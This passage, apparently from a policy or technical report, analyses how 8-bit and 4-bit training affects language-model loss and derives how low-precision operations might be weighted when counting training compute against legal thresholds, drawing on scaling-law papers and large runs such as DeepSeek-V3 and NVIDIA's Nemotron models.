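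Much of that difference probably comes from the team's choice of what to round. In each of a linear layer's three matrix multiplications, the team rounded only one of the two inputs, chosen by testing which could be rounded with the least harm. In those tests, which used a 3-bit format, rounding one of the other inputs raised the loss by up to 2%. Every multiplication in the main experiments therefore had a 16-bit input. As Kumar and colleagues note, current chips need both inputs in the same precision, so this kind of rounding wouldn't speed up training. Under the US chip rule's convention, where the wider input sets the bit length, all these "4-bit" operations would count as 16-bit.

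The team's best precision of 4 to 8 bits is based on the same measure of training compute that Kumar and colleagues used, which is proportional to N × D × P. This range holds for budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations, which include both legal thresholds. But the best precision rises with the budget, because a larger budget allows more training text and the penalty for low precision grows with the amount of text.

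### Better rounding at 4 bits

Kumar and colleagues' low estimate for 4 bits also depends on their method of rounding. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) also rounded only the forward pass, mainly to integers, but they prepared the numbers first. One very large number in a group forces a large scale, which makes small numbers round to zero. To prevent this, they applied a Hadamard transform, a reversible mixing of the numbers that spreads a large value over its neighbours, turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), for example. They then chose the scale with the smallest average squared error. In the backward pass, they discarded corrections for numbers that rounding had changed a lot, because these are unreliable.

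They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters on up to 80 billion tokens and fitted a multiplier eff(P), which plays the same role as f(P):

| Bits per number | Multiplier eff(P) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.02 |

Rounding to 8 bits did no measurable harm, and the value slightly above 1 is presumably noise in the fit. At 4 bits, a model kept 70% of its effective parameters, compared with 19% under Kumar and colleagues' law. The two groups used different rounding methods, architectures and data, but the rounding method probably explains most of the gap. The value of a 4-bit operation can therefore rise as developers find better training methods.

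Panferov and colleagues also report that 4-bit models can beat BF16 models that take up more memory, but that comparison doesn't hold training compute fixed. For the same memory, a 4-bit model can have four times as many parameters, and they trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. Their example compares a 4-bit model with 400 million parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens, to a BF16 model with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion. The 4-bit model uses 16 times as many training operations, or four times as many after bit-length weighting.

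The claim that 4 bits is the best precision refers to the resources needed to run the finished model, measured as N × P, and assumes that training compute and data are not a constraint. This is a sensible way to choose a format for a model with many users. For a training threshold, the useful result is the multiplier of 0.70, which comes from comparing models with the same N and D.

### Rounding the backward pass

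The backward pass makes up two thirds of training operations. If a developer does the forward pass in 4 bits and the backward pass in 16, weighting operations by bit length reduces the run's count only to 75% of its raw count. To get most of the speed of 4-bit training, or most of the discount from weighting, the developer has to use low precision in the backward pass too.

Low precision can make training fail outright. Anand and Su trained nearly a thousand language models, with 2 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^19 operations each, using microscaling formats in both the forward and backward passes. Training eventually became unstable with every combination of formats, especially when they trained the larger models for longer. Typically, the gradients (the corrections computed in the backward pass) grew out of control before the loss jumped.

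They traced much of the problem to layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in a layer at a standard size. Its weights tend to cluster close to 1, and a shared power-of-two scale represents such clusters poorly. Suppose a block of MXFP8 numbers contains 0.89, 0.93 and a maximum of 0.97. The scale is 0.5/256, because 0.5 is the largest power of two below 0.97 and 256 is the largest that E4M3 can represent. Dividing by the scale gives about 456, 476 and 497, all above the format's maximum of 448. The chip clips all three to 448, which converts back to 0.875, so the differences between them are lost.

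Anand and Su tested whether a failing run could recover, using a small network that was stable in FP32 but failed in MXFP8 at around step 5,100. Switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, while switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Leaving the layer-normalisation weights unrounded also delayed it considerably.

Rounding only the forward pass, or keeping the activations in BF16, made training stable in the language models. With 8-bit weights and BF16 activations, the loss was competitive with full BF16 training. The instability depends on which numbers the developer rounds, so it doesn't show that 8-bit training generally fails. The experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Panferov and colleagues leave a gap here because they rounded only the forward pass, which avoids this kind of failure.

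Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, got both passes to work in 4 bits. They used MXFP4 for all three matrix multiplications in the linear layers, mostly in models with 30 to 200 million parameters and 25 to 800 tokens per parameter. They also trained selected models of up to about 7 billion parameters to check that training stayed stable. Their law separates the effects of the two passes:

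L = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E.

The multiplier eff_N depends on precision in the forward pass, where rounding limits what the model can represent and so acts like a loss of parameters. The multiplier eff_D depends on precision in the backward pass, where rounding makes each correction less accurate, so the model needs more text to learn the same amount. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, so they had little reason to include the second effect.

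Castro and colleagues conclude that FP4 can be "optimal", meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing time. They assume that speed is inversely proportional to bit width, which makes FP4 twice as fast as FP8. Under that assumption, FP4 is optimal for many combinations of model size and amount of training text, including those of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On an NVIDIA RTX 5090, their software ran linear layers almost twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so the assumption is reasonable for that part of the work. As with Kumar and colleagues' optimum, the faster format is better if the time it saves more than makes up for the loss in quality. The fitted law comes from models thousands of times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

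### Larger FP4 experiments

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares 4-bit recipes at a more realistic scale. It covers a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, about 3 billion of which are used for each token, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives about 4.8 × 10^22 operations for the dense run. That is about 1/2,000 of the 10^26 threshold, but over a hundred times more than the largest run used to fit any of the scaling laws above.

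Their best recipe ended with a training loss less than 1.2% above BF16 for the dense model and less than 0.81% above it for the mixture-of-experts model. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, these gaps were larger by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively, which is more than the variation the team saw across three repeated runs. The team kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16 in all four runs. When they put every layer of the dense model in FP4, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, even with the best recipe.

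The results give some support to the idea that low precision does more harm in longer runs. With all layers of the mixture-of-experts model in FP4, the gap to BF16 grew throughout training for every recipe tested. But the 8-billion-parameter run can't confirm or refute the prediction of a critical data size, because it stopped at 1 trillion tokens, just short of the 1.1 trillion at which more data would start to make the model worse under the Tencent team's formula.

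*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) shows how much the choice of recipe matters for a single model. Six 4-bit recipes for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 160 billion tokens ended with losses 0.87% to 2.88% above BF16. The best and worst recipes both used NVFP4, and the best kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16. A recipe with MXFP4, which has coarser scales, ended 2.11% above BF16, better than three of the NVFP4 recipes. These figures come from the last batch of text in each run, so small differences between recipes may be noise, but the threefold range is unlikely to be.

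The table below compares the penalties, expressed as percentage increases in loss over 16-bit training. The first two rows are calculated from the fitted laws for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and the second assumes a block size of 128. The last two rows are direct measurements.

| Experiment | Parameters; tokens | What was in low precision | Penalty at 8 bits | Penalty at 4 bits |
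|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 30–220 million; up to 26 billion | Forward pass, integers | 0.5% (f = 0.83) | 6% (f = 0.19) |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | 41–679 million; up to 100 billion | One input of each multiplication | Under 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Panferov and colleagues | 30–800 million; up to 80 billion | Forward pass, integers | None (eff = 1.02) | eff = 0.70 |
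| Anand and Su | Up to 5 × 10^19 operations | Both passes, microscaling formats | Unstable; competitive with BF16 after fixes | Not reported |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion; 160 billion | Both passes, six FP4 recipes | Not reported | 0.87–2.88% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion and 30 billion; 1 trillion | Both passes, last 15% of layers in BF16 | Not reported | Under 1.2% and under 0.81% |

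The larger experiments are better evidence about 4-bit training because they used rounding in both the forward and backward passes, and in formats that chips support. In these experiments, 4-bit training with a good recipe raised the loss by around 1%. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a 1% increase could cancel the benefit of a substantial share of a run's operations.

### Why recipes disagree more at 4 bits

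Training at 8 bits leaves room for an imperfect recipe. Rounding to E4M3 changes an ordinary value by at most about 6%, while FP4 has no values between 4 and 6, so rounding changes a 5 by 20%. Castro and colleagues treat FP8 as the lossless baseline, and they cite earlier 8-bit integer methods whose accuracy was within 0.1% of full precision or comparable to FP16. Because FP4's errors are so large, each detail of the recipe affects the final loss, and improving one part can make another worse.

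One such choice is how to round gradients. Ordinary rounding turns every 4.5 into 4, and if many gradients are off in the same direction, the errors build up over training. Stochastic rounding turns 4.5 into 4 three quarters of the time and 6 one quarter of the time, so the average is right, but the average squared error in this example is three times as large as with ordinary rounding. Agrusa and colleagues replaced stochastic rounding with a method that uses random rotations and a corrected scale for each block. It also gets the average right but adds less noise. This change, together with a better choice of scales for the other numbers in the backward pass, gave the largest single improvement in their recipe. Applying the same method to those other numbers brought no clear benefit.

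The forward pass groups the weight matrix along one dimension and the backward pass along the other, so the same weight can round to different values in the two passes. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe avoids this with square blocks, which give the same values in both passes but make the scales coarser. Agrusa and colleagues use finer, one-dimensional blocks and round the already rounded weights again for the backward pass, which keeps the two versions close but not identical. The finer blocks lowered the loss in their tests.

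Smaller rounding errors don't guarantee a lower training loss. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, NVFP4 had smaller errors than MXFP4 in all 288 comparisons of one of the backward multiplications, but a hybrid recipe designed around the two formats ended with a training loss 1.99% higher than the MXFP4 recipe's.

Short experiments can misrank training recipes. In Agrusa and colleagues' tests, weaker recipes often looked better than the strongest ones at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. The gap to BF16 also widened near the end of training, when the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). A close variant of their best recipe had earlier worked in small models with no high-precision layers, but training without those layers later diverged in the 8-billion-parameter model. None of the runs behind the scaling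 laws of Kumar, Panferov or the Tencent team reached 150 billion tokens, so their 4-bit multipliers could be too generous for long training.

A higher loss may matter less for task performance, which is closer to what a threshold is meant to capture. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares NVFP4 and BF16 in supervised fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage in which a model learns from example answers. The loss gap widened as the learning rate fell, but the two formats scored about the same on AIME, a mathematics competition. Across three runs each, the NVFP4 models averaged 62% on the 2024 problems and 47% on the 2025 problems, against 60% and 48% for BF16. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points, and a test this small could easily miss a modest loss of ability.

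## Deriving the worth of a low-precision operation from scaling laws

The controlled experiments measured how much low precision raises the loss. To choose a counting rule, a regulator needs to convert that increase into the number of 16-bit operations that would have produced an equally good model. If a run of C operations at P-bit precision reaches the same loss as a 16-bit run of w × C operations, then weighting each P-bit operation by w makes the count track loss. Equal counting sets w to 1 at every precision, and bit-length weighting sets it to P/16.

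### From effective parameters to a weight

Kumar and colleagues don't derive such a weight. The derivation below is new, but it needs only their law and some algebra.

Suppose that precision affects the loss only by shrinking the number of useful parameters from N to f(P) × N. The loss is then

L = A × (f(P) × N)^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E.

Write M for the effective number of parameters, f(P) × N. In terms of M and D, this is the ordinary Chinchilla law:

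L = A × M^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E.

The developer can spend C = 6ND operations. Since N = M/f(P), the same budget in terms of M is

6 × M × D = f(P) × C.

At a given precision f(P) is a constant, so choosing N amounts to choosing M. The developer therefore has to find the M and D that minimise the ordinary Chinchilla loss on a budget of f(P) × C. A developer with f(P) × C operations at full precision has exactly the same problem, and so can reach exactly the same loss:

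L_best(C, P) = L_best(f(P) × C, full precision).

The ideal weight is therefore f(P). It does not depend on the constants A, B, α, β and E, and the law does not imply that it is proportional to P.

The result assumes that the developer adjusts the number of parameters and training tokens to suit the precision. When α = β, as in Kumar and colleagues' fit, the best low-precision model has 1/√f(P) times as many parameters as the best full-precision model trained with the same number of operations, and trains on √f(P) times as many tokens. For f(P) = 0.19, that means 2.3 times as many parameters and 44% as many tokens.

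### What the fitted constants give

With the offsets n from Kumar and colleagues' appendix, the three factors at 4 bits are

weights: 1 − e^(−4/2.6745 + 0.3037) = 0.70,

activations: 1 − e^(−4/2.2102 + 1.4072) = 0.33,

attention cache: 1 − e^(−4/0.9578 + 2.4185) = 0.83.

Their product is f(4) = 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.99 at 16.

The paper leaves the sign of the offset unclear, but its main result shows that it is positive. With a plus sign, f(P)/P is largest at about 7 bits, which matches the published optimum of 7 to 8. A minus sign would instead make f(4) equal 0.80, and f(P)/P would keep rising down to a single bit.

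On this fit, equal counting is closer to the ideal weight at 8 bits. It overstates an 8-bit run by about 20%, while bit-length weighting understates it by 40%. At 4 bits, bit-length weighting is closer because it overstates the run by about 30%, while equal counting overstates it fivefold.

The 4-bit result does not hold under a different method. With the multipliers of Panferov and colleagues, 1.02 at 8 bits and 0.70 at 4 bits, the same derivation shows that equal counting is almost exactly right at 8 bits. At 4 bits, equal counting overstates the run by 43%, but bit-length weighting does worse, counting the run at barely a third of its worth.

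The same substitution works for Castro and colleagues' two multipliers. If M = eff_N × N and T = eff_D × D, then 6 × M × T = eff_N × eff_D × C, so the ideal weight is eff_N × eff_D. The fitted values for their 4-bit method are 0.64 and 0.94, so the weight is 0.60 relative to 8-bit training, which they treat as lossless.

| Precision | Kumar and colleagues | Panferov and colleagues | Castro and colleagues | Bit-length weighting | Equal counting |
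|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1 (assumed) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4-bit | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 |

A 4-bit run of 2 × 10^26 operations would be worth 0.4 × 10^26, 1.4 × 10^26 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations at high precision, depending on the fit. The first value is well below a threshold of 10^26, and the other two are above it.

The choice between integers and floating point explains little of the gap. When Kumar and colleagues refitted the factor for the weights with floating-point runs, their constants gave 0.73 at 4 bits instead of 0.70. Panferov and colleagues found FP4 slightly worse than 4-bit integers. The activations matter more, since their factor of 0.33 accounts for most of the reduction in Kumar and colleagues' product. Part of that reduction comes from their coarse scaling. In a separate test, activations with one scale per channel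 did about as well as weights with one scale per matrix.

Other methods do far worse with the same number of bits. Castro and colleagues fitted their law to several earlier methods, using models with 30 million parameters. One of them, LUQ, has multipliers of 0.50 and 0.15 with 4-bit integers, for a weight of about 0.08. With FP4, its weight is below 0.001. Two more methods were too unstable to fit. Some of these methods were not designed for FP4, which puts them at a disadvantage, but the comparison shows that the value of a 4-bit operation depends on the training method. A rule that set the weight at 0.19 would have been wrong within months, and a weight of 0.60 would give far too much credit to operations that contribute almost nothing because the developer used a poor method.

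### Forward and backward operations

The weights of 0.19 and 0.70 come from rounding only the forward pass, so they are probably too high for a run entirely in 4 bits.

If a run keeps its backward pass in 16 bits, bit-length weighting gives 83% of the raw count with an 8-bit forward pass and 75% with a 4-bit one. The 83% happens to equal Kumar and colleagues' f(8). The 75% is close to Panferov and colleagues' 0.70 but far above Kumar and colleagues' 0.19. Bit-length weighting does well in these cases mainly because it discounts so few of the operations.

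A deeper problem with adding up weighted operations is that a low-precision forward pass also lowers the value of the higher-precision operations that follow it, which a sum of separate weights can't express. Under Castro and colleagues' scaling law, a run with FP4 in the forward pass and FP8 in the backward pass is worth 0.64 of an all-FP8 run. The backward operations are two thirds of the total, so if each counts as one, they already contribute 0.67. The forward operations would need a negative weight, about −0.08, to bring the sum down to 0.64, and no sensible rule would subtract operations from a developer's total.

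Direct measurements also show a difference between the forward and backward passes. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 430 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens and rounded each pass to NVFP4 separately. Rounding the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94%, and rounding the backward pass with a good method raised it by 0.36%. Since the backward pass has twice as many operations, rounding did about five times as much harm per operation in the forward pass, but a weight based only on bit width would be the same for both.

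### Models trained on more text than the optimum

The derivation assumes that the developer can choose N and D freely. In practice, developers often train a fairly small model on much more text than would minimise the loss for the training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run. With Kumar and colleagues' constants, the loss is lowest at about 18 tokens per parameter. They give a ratio of roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

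In such a model, nearly all the loss that the developer could still remove comes from the limited number of parameters rather than the limited amount of text, and low precision affects the parameter part. In the extreme case where only the parameter term matters, a low-precision model with N parameters is as good as a full-precision one with f(P) × N parameters. If both have the same number of tokens per parameter, the full-precision model also needs only f(P) times as much text. It therefore needs f(P)² × C operations, and the ideal weight drops from f(P) to f(P)².

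At 2,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues' constants give a weight of about 0.71 at 8 bits and 0.04 at 4 bits. If Panferov and colleagues' multiplier of 0.70 is combined with the same exponents, the 4-bit weight falls to about 0.5 at that ratio. So even under the law most favourable to a fixed weight, the right weight depends on how long the developer trains.

These weights also assume that developers run each model at the precision it was trained in. Many developers instead round a 16-bit model after training to make it cheaper to run, and Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does less damage to models trained in low precision. If a model trained in 16 bits and one trained in 4 bits both run in 4 bits, the first loses part of its advantage, and the 4-bit training operations were worth more than f(4).

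### When the harm does not shrink with scale

A fixed weight also has to hold as runs get larger. Call the part of the loss above E the removable loss, R. For full-precision runs with the best N and D, the Chinchilla law gives

R ∝ C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β).

With Kumar and colleagues' exponents κ is about 1/4, so R halves when compute grows 16-fold. On logarithmic axes, R against C is a straight line. A fixed weight exists only if the low-precision results form the same line, shifted sideways by a constant distance. If low precision instead adds an amount Δ to the loss, the weight is

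w = (1 + Δ/R)^(−1/κ) ≈ (1 + Δ/R)^(−4),

which depends on how large Δ is compared with the loss that is still removable.

For example, Kim and colleagues' best recipe with NVFP4 in both passes raised the loss from 3.245 to 3.280, so Δ is 0.035. For a model of that size, Kumar and colleagues' constants give an R of about 0.40, and therefore a weight of 0.71. This is only a rough conversion, because the constants come from a different dataset. If the same Δ occurred in a run large enough to bring R down to 0.10, the weight would be 0.30.

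Whether Δ shrinks along with R is therefore decisive. Under Kumar and colleagues' law it does. Kim and colleagues argue that part of it never does, and they extend Castro and colleagues' law with two terms that depend on neither N nor D:

L = (A × (ρ_N × N)^(−α) + B × (ρ_D × D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E.

The multipliers ρ_N and ρ_D correspond to eff_N and eff_D. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, are lasting errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes.

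They illustrate the forward error with a single weight θ whose loss is (θ − 1/4)², when the forward pass can use only whole numbers. The best whole number is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But at 0 the gradient pushes the stored weight up until it crosses 1/2 and rounds to 1. At 1, the gradient pushes it back down three times as hard, so the rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0, and its average loss is 3/16. Longer training doesn't help, because the stored weight stays near the rounding boundary.

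To test the law, they trained 375 models and also used 84 runs published by Castro and colleagues. They fitted both laws to smaller models or shorter runs and used them to predict the rest. The new law had a lower squared error in every comparison, by a factor of 1.6 to 11. Most of the improvement came from ε_f. Removing it tripled the squared error, while removing ε_b raised it by only 9%, so the evidence for a lasting forward error is much stronger than the evidence for a backward one.

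A lasting error makes the weight of a low-precision operation fall as compute grows. Suppose low precision leaves a lasting error of just 0.01 and does no other harm. The weight is 0.68 when R is 0.10, but after compute has grown 10,000-fold, R is 0.01 and the weight is 0.06. With such an error, no number of 4-bit operations could match a sufficiently large full-precision run.

The hardware trade-off that Kim and colleagues calculate gives a less hypothetical estimate. They assume that MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and, in one example, that NVFP4 is 3 times as fast. The best choice for the forward pass then switches from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at a budget of about 10^20 BF16-equivalent operations, and the best choice for the backward pass has also switched by about 5 × 10^22. Somewhere between these budgets, an all-NVFP4 run and an all-MXFP8 run with the same budget reach the same loss. The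 NVFP4 run performs 3/1.8 times as many operations, so each one is worth 0.6 of an MXFP8 operation at that point. Under this scaling law, an NVFP4 operation is worth less at larger budgets, including every budget near a legal threshold.

These estimates extrapolate a long way, since Kim and colleagues' largest run took about 2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/500,000 of 10^26. The older law without lasting errors also explained 99% of the variation in held-out losses on their models, so the data don't rule it out. A term that looks constant over a narrow range of sizes might still shrink slowly.

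The Tencent team's law leads to the same difficulty for a different reason. Its penalty is proportional to D^β/N^α. If α and β are similar and a developer scales up N and D together, the penalty stays roughly constant while R shrinks, so it behaves like a lasting error. Kim and colleagues' survey of earlier laws includes another law with a penalty of this form, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 for models trained with a rounded forward pass.

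### A model in which rounding changes the exponent

Fitted laws can't show what happens far beyond the data. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (Wang and Mahoney, 2026) instead studies a two-layer linear model, which is simple enough for proofs. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that turns each input into M features, and training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the features into a prediction. The inputs are random, and their variance in direction j falls as j^(−a), so it is concentrated in a few directions. A second exponent b, between 1 and a, describes how much each direction contributes to the correct answer.

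At each training step, the model uses one copy of the features in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. Wang and Mahoney round the two copies separately with stochastic rounding. All other arithmetic is exact. The final predictor is the average of the second layer's weights over all of training.

They then choose the model width and training time that minimize error for each compute budget C, and find how fast that error falls as C grows. The table gives the exponents and their values at a = 2 and b = 1.5, the settings used in their simulations. The last column comes from comparing each exponent with the one for exact arithmetic.

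| Rounded copy of the features | Lowest error falls as | For a = 2, b = 1.5 | Ideal weight when C grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | C^(−1/6) | Stays at 1 |
| Forward only | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | C^(−1/6) | Constant |
| Backward only | C^(−(b−1)/(a+b)) | C^(−1/7) | Falls by a factor of 3.7 |
| Both | C^(−(b−1)/(2a)) | C^(−1/8) | Falls by a factor of 10 |

When only the forward copy is rounded, the line keeps its slope, so a low-precision operation has a fixed weight. When both copies are rounded, a run of C operations matches an exact run whose size grows only as C^(3/4), so the weight falls as C^(−1/4). The error still goes to zero, unlike in Kim and colleagues' law, because the random rounding errors partly cancel as the number of features grows.

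Wang and Mahoney also show that a developer could avoid the slowdown by adding precision as the model grows. For a = 2 and b = 1.5, each 16-fold increase in width requires about one more mantissa bit in the backward pass and two more in the two passes combined. The error then falls almost as fast as with exact arithmetic.

Few of these details carry over to language models. A language model learns its features instead of keeping them random, and it has many layers through which rounding errors can spread. Real 4-bit recipes also round weights and gradients, and their formats have a limited range, whereas the number grid in the theory covers values of any size. Even the ranking of the two passes depends on the averaging step. If the predictor is the final weights instead of the average, forward rounding does more harm than backward rounding in the theory, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

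The exponents can fail to hold even in the simple model. When Wang and Mahoney simulated it with both copies rounded to one mantissa bit, the error fell faster than C^(−1/8), which they attribute to settings outside the theorem's conditions. They also trained a six-layer transformer on 200 million tokens and found that its loss changed when the two passes shared one rounded copy of the activations. They did not measure how the loss scales with compute, so the exponents 1/7 and 1/8 are not a basis for a legal weight. Still, the theory gives a worked example in which the right weight depends on where the rounding happens and on the size of the run.

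A threshold needs a weight only for runs near it. At 8 bits, a weight of one is probably close enough, even if the harm from low precision grows somewhat with scale. Each extra mantissa bit cuts the variance of the rounding error about fourfold, and the 8-bit format E4M3 has two more mantissa bits than FP4, so its rounding error has about a sixteenth of the variance. At 4 bits, the weight could change considerably between the small experiments and 10^26 operations. Only comparisons between much larger runs could determine it, and the result would hold for the recipes those runs used.

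## Large training runs in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Some developers have published details of low-precision training runs that used 10^24 operations or more, thousands of times as many as the runs behind the scaling laws. Developers rarely pay for a second run of that size in high precision to compare the results, so the evidence on quality comes mostly from smaller models, short side runs and benchmark scores.

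### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit training

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion active parameters as N, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), it was the first open-source large model to use FP8 for training.

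DeepSeek ran all three matrix multiplications of the linear layers in FP8, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used BF16 or FP32 for the attention computation, normalisation layers, input and output layers, and the gating step that decides which experts process a token. It also kept the master weights and accumulated gradients in FP32.

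DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800 chips, which kept only about 14 bits of each running sum during FP8 multiplication. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%, so DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums to FP32 after every 128 products. It also used one scaling factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. When DeepSeek tried 128-by-128 blocks on the gradients that carry the error back through the network, a model with 16 billion parameters diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

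To compare FP8 with BF16, DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model on about 0.9 trillion. The loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16, which DeepSeek considers well within the normal variation between training runs. This is good evidence that FP8 works at a useful scale, but both comparisons covered less than a tenth of V3's training text, so they could have missed a gap that appears late in training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's custom software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods had not been stable enough to save money. It recommends checking whether each new method matches BF16, including on architectures and settings other than those its developers tuned it for.

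### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run

Unlike DeepSeek-V3, the 4-bit run in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* has a comparison run of the same size and length. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Each run used 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of 10^26.

The 16% of linear layers that NVIDIA left in BF16 were those in the first two and last eight blocks of the network. This was cautious, since training remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16 in a side run that branched off after 3.4 trillion tokens. NVIDIA also kept the input and output layers in higher precision.

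For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. After 8 trillion tokens, NVIDIA began to lower the learning rate, and the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%. According to NVIDIA's tests, switching to BF16 for this last phase would have reduced the gap. The comparison does not measure any harm from FP8, because there was no BF16 run.

On benchmarks, the two models were about equal:

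| Test | FP8 score | NVFP4 score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 74.3 | 74.3 |

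The NVFP4 model did worse on eight of the fourteen tests, better on five and the same on one. It did worse on both programming tests, which NVIDIA suspects is noise because the MBPP+ score fell at the last checkpoint. On individual tests, its score ranged from 3.2 points lower to 3.7 points higher. With that much variation, a true average deficit of about one point could have gone unnoticed.

### Models pretrained in 4 bits in 2026

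NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to pretrain two larger models, both mixture-of-experts models, and released them publicly. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text, and it uses most of the operations.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120.6 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens, using about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. Linear layers used NVFP4 by default, but NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network, the linear layers around attention, the input layer and several smaller parts in BF16. Another group of layers used MXFP8 because too many of its values had rounded to zero in 4 bits at smaller scales.

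Rounding to zero also showed up in the gradients. By the end of pretraining, 7% of the model's parameters had a gradient of exactly zero, so the backward pass gave no information about how to change them. When NVIDIA trained a smaller model on 1 trillion tokens in each format, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. This looks a little like the shrinking number of useful parameters in Kumar and colleagues' law. But many of the same gradients were below 10^−12 even in BF16, so the model may have lost little when they became zero. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained NVFP4 model to BF16, the number of zeros fell back to the BF16 level.

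NVIDIA also tested whether higher precision would improve Super itself. After 19 trillion tokens, it switched a copy entirely to MXFP8 and trained it on another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no benchmark score showed a lasting gain, so NVIDIA stayed with NVFP4 to the end. The result suggests that part of the 4-bit loss gap has no effect on measured ability. It doesn't show how good Super would have been without any 4-bit training, since the copy had already trained on 19 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

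The larger model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports pretraining it on 20 trillion tokens with the same recipe. That amounts to about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. NVIDIA says this is, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training.

To check quality, NVIDIA copied Ultra at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. In NVIDIA's earlier work, such a switch had closed most of the gap in loss with a high-precision run, so the difference is a reasonable proxy for the harm done by 4-bit training.

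However, it is probably too low for the finished model. NVIDIA took all three copies while the learning rate was still at its peak, and in the 12-billion-parameter run the gap grew by more than half once the learning rate fell. The last copy's gap of 0.03% is especially misleading, since the gap shrank only because training was failing in both formats at that point.

That failure was the second of two. The first came at around 8 trillion tokens, after NVIDIA began summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication. Some contributions were too small to register in the 16-bit sums. NVIDIA restarted from an earlier checkpoint with FP32 sums, and training recovered. This failure came from 16-bit arithmetic, which bit-length weighting would count at full value.

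NVIDIA never found the cause of the second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens. After switching to BF16 did not help, it went back to 15 trillion tokens, started lowering the learning rate early and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens in total. NVFP4 could still have been the cause, because the switch may have come too late. In Anand and Su's small network, such a switch prevented the failure only if it came early enough, and in Ultra the activations in the early layers had started to grow unusually at around 7.5 trillion tokens.

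Ultra is a strong model for its size. Its base version scored 79% on MMLU-Pro, against 63% to 69% for four other open base models, including one from DeepSeek. This shows that 4-bit pretraining can produce a strong model, but it is little evidence of how much a 4-bit operation is worth, because the models differ in almost everything else. For example, NVIDIA added synthetic questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks. In a separate experiment, adding such data raised a related model's score on GPQA, a science test, from 31% to 42%.

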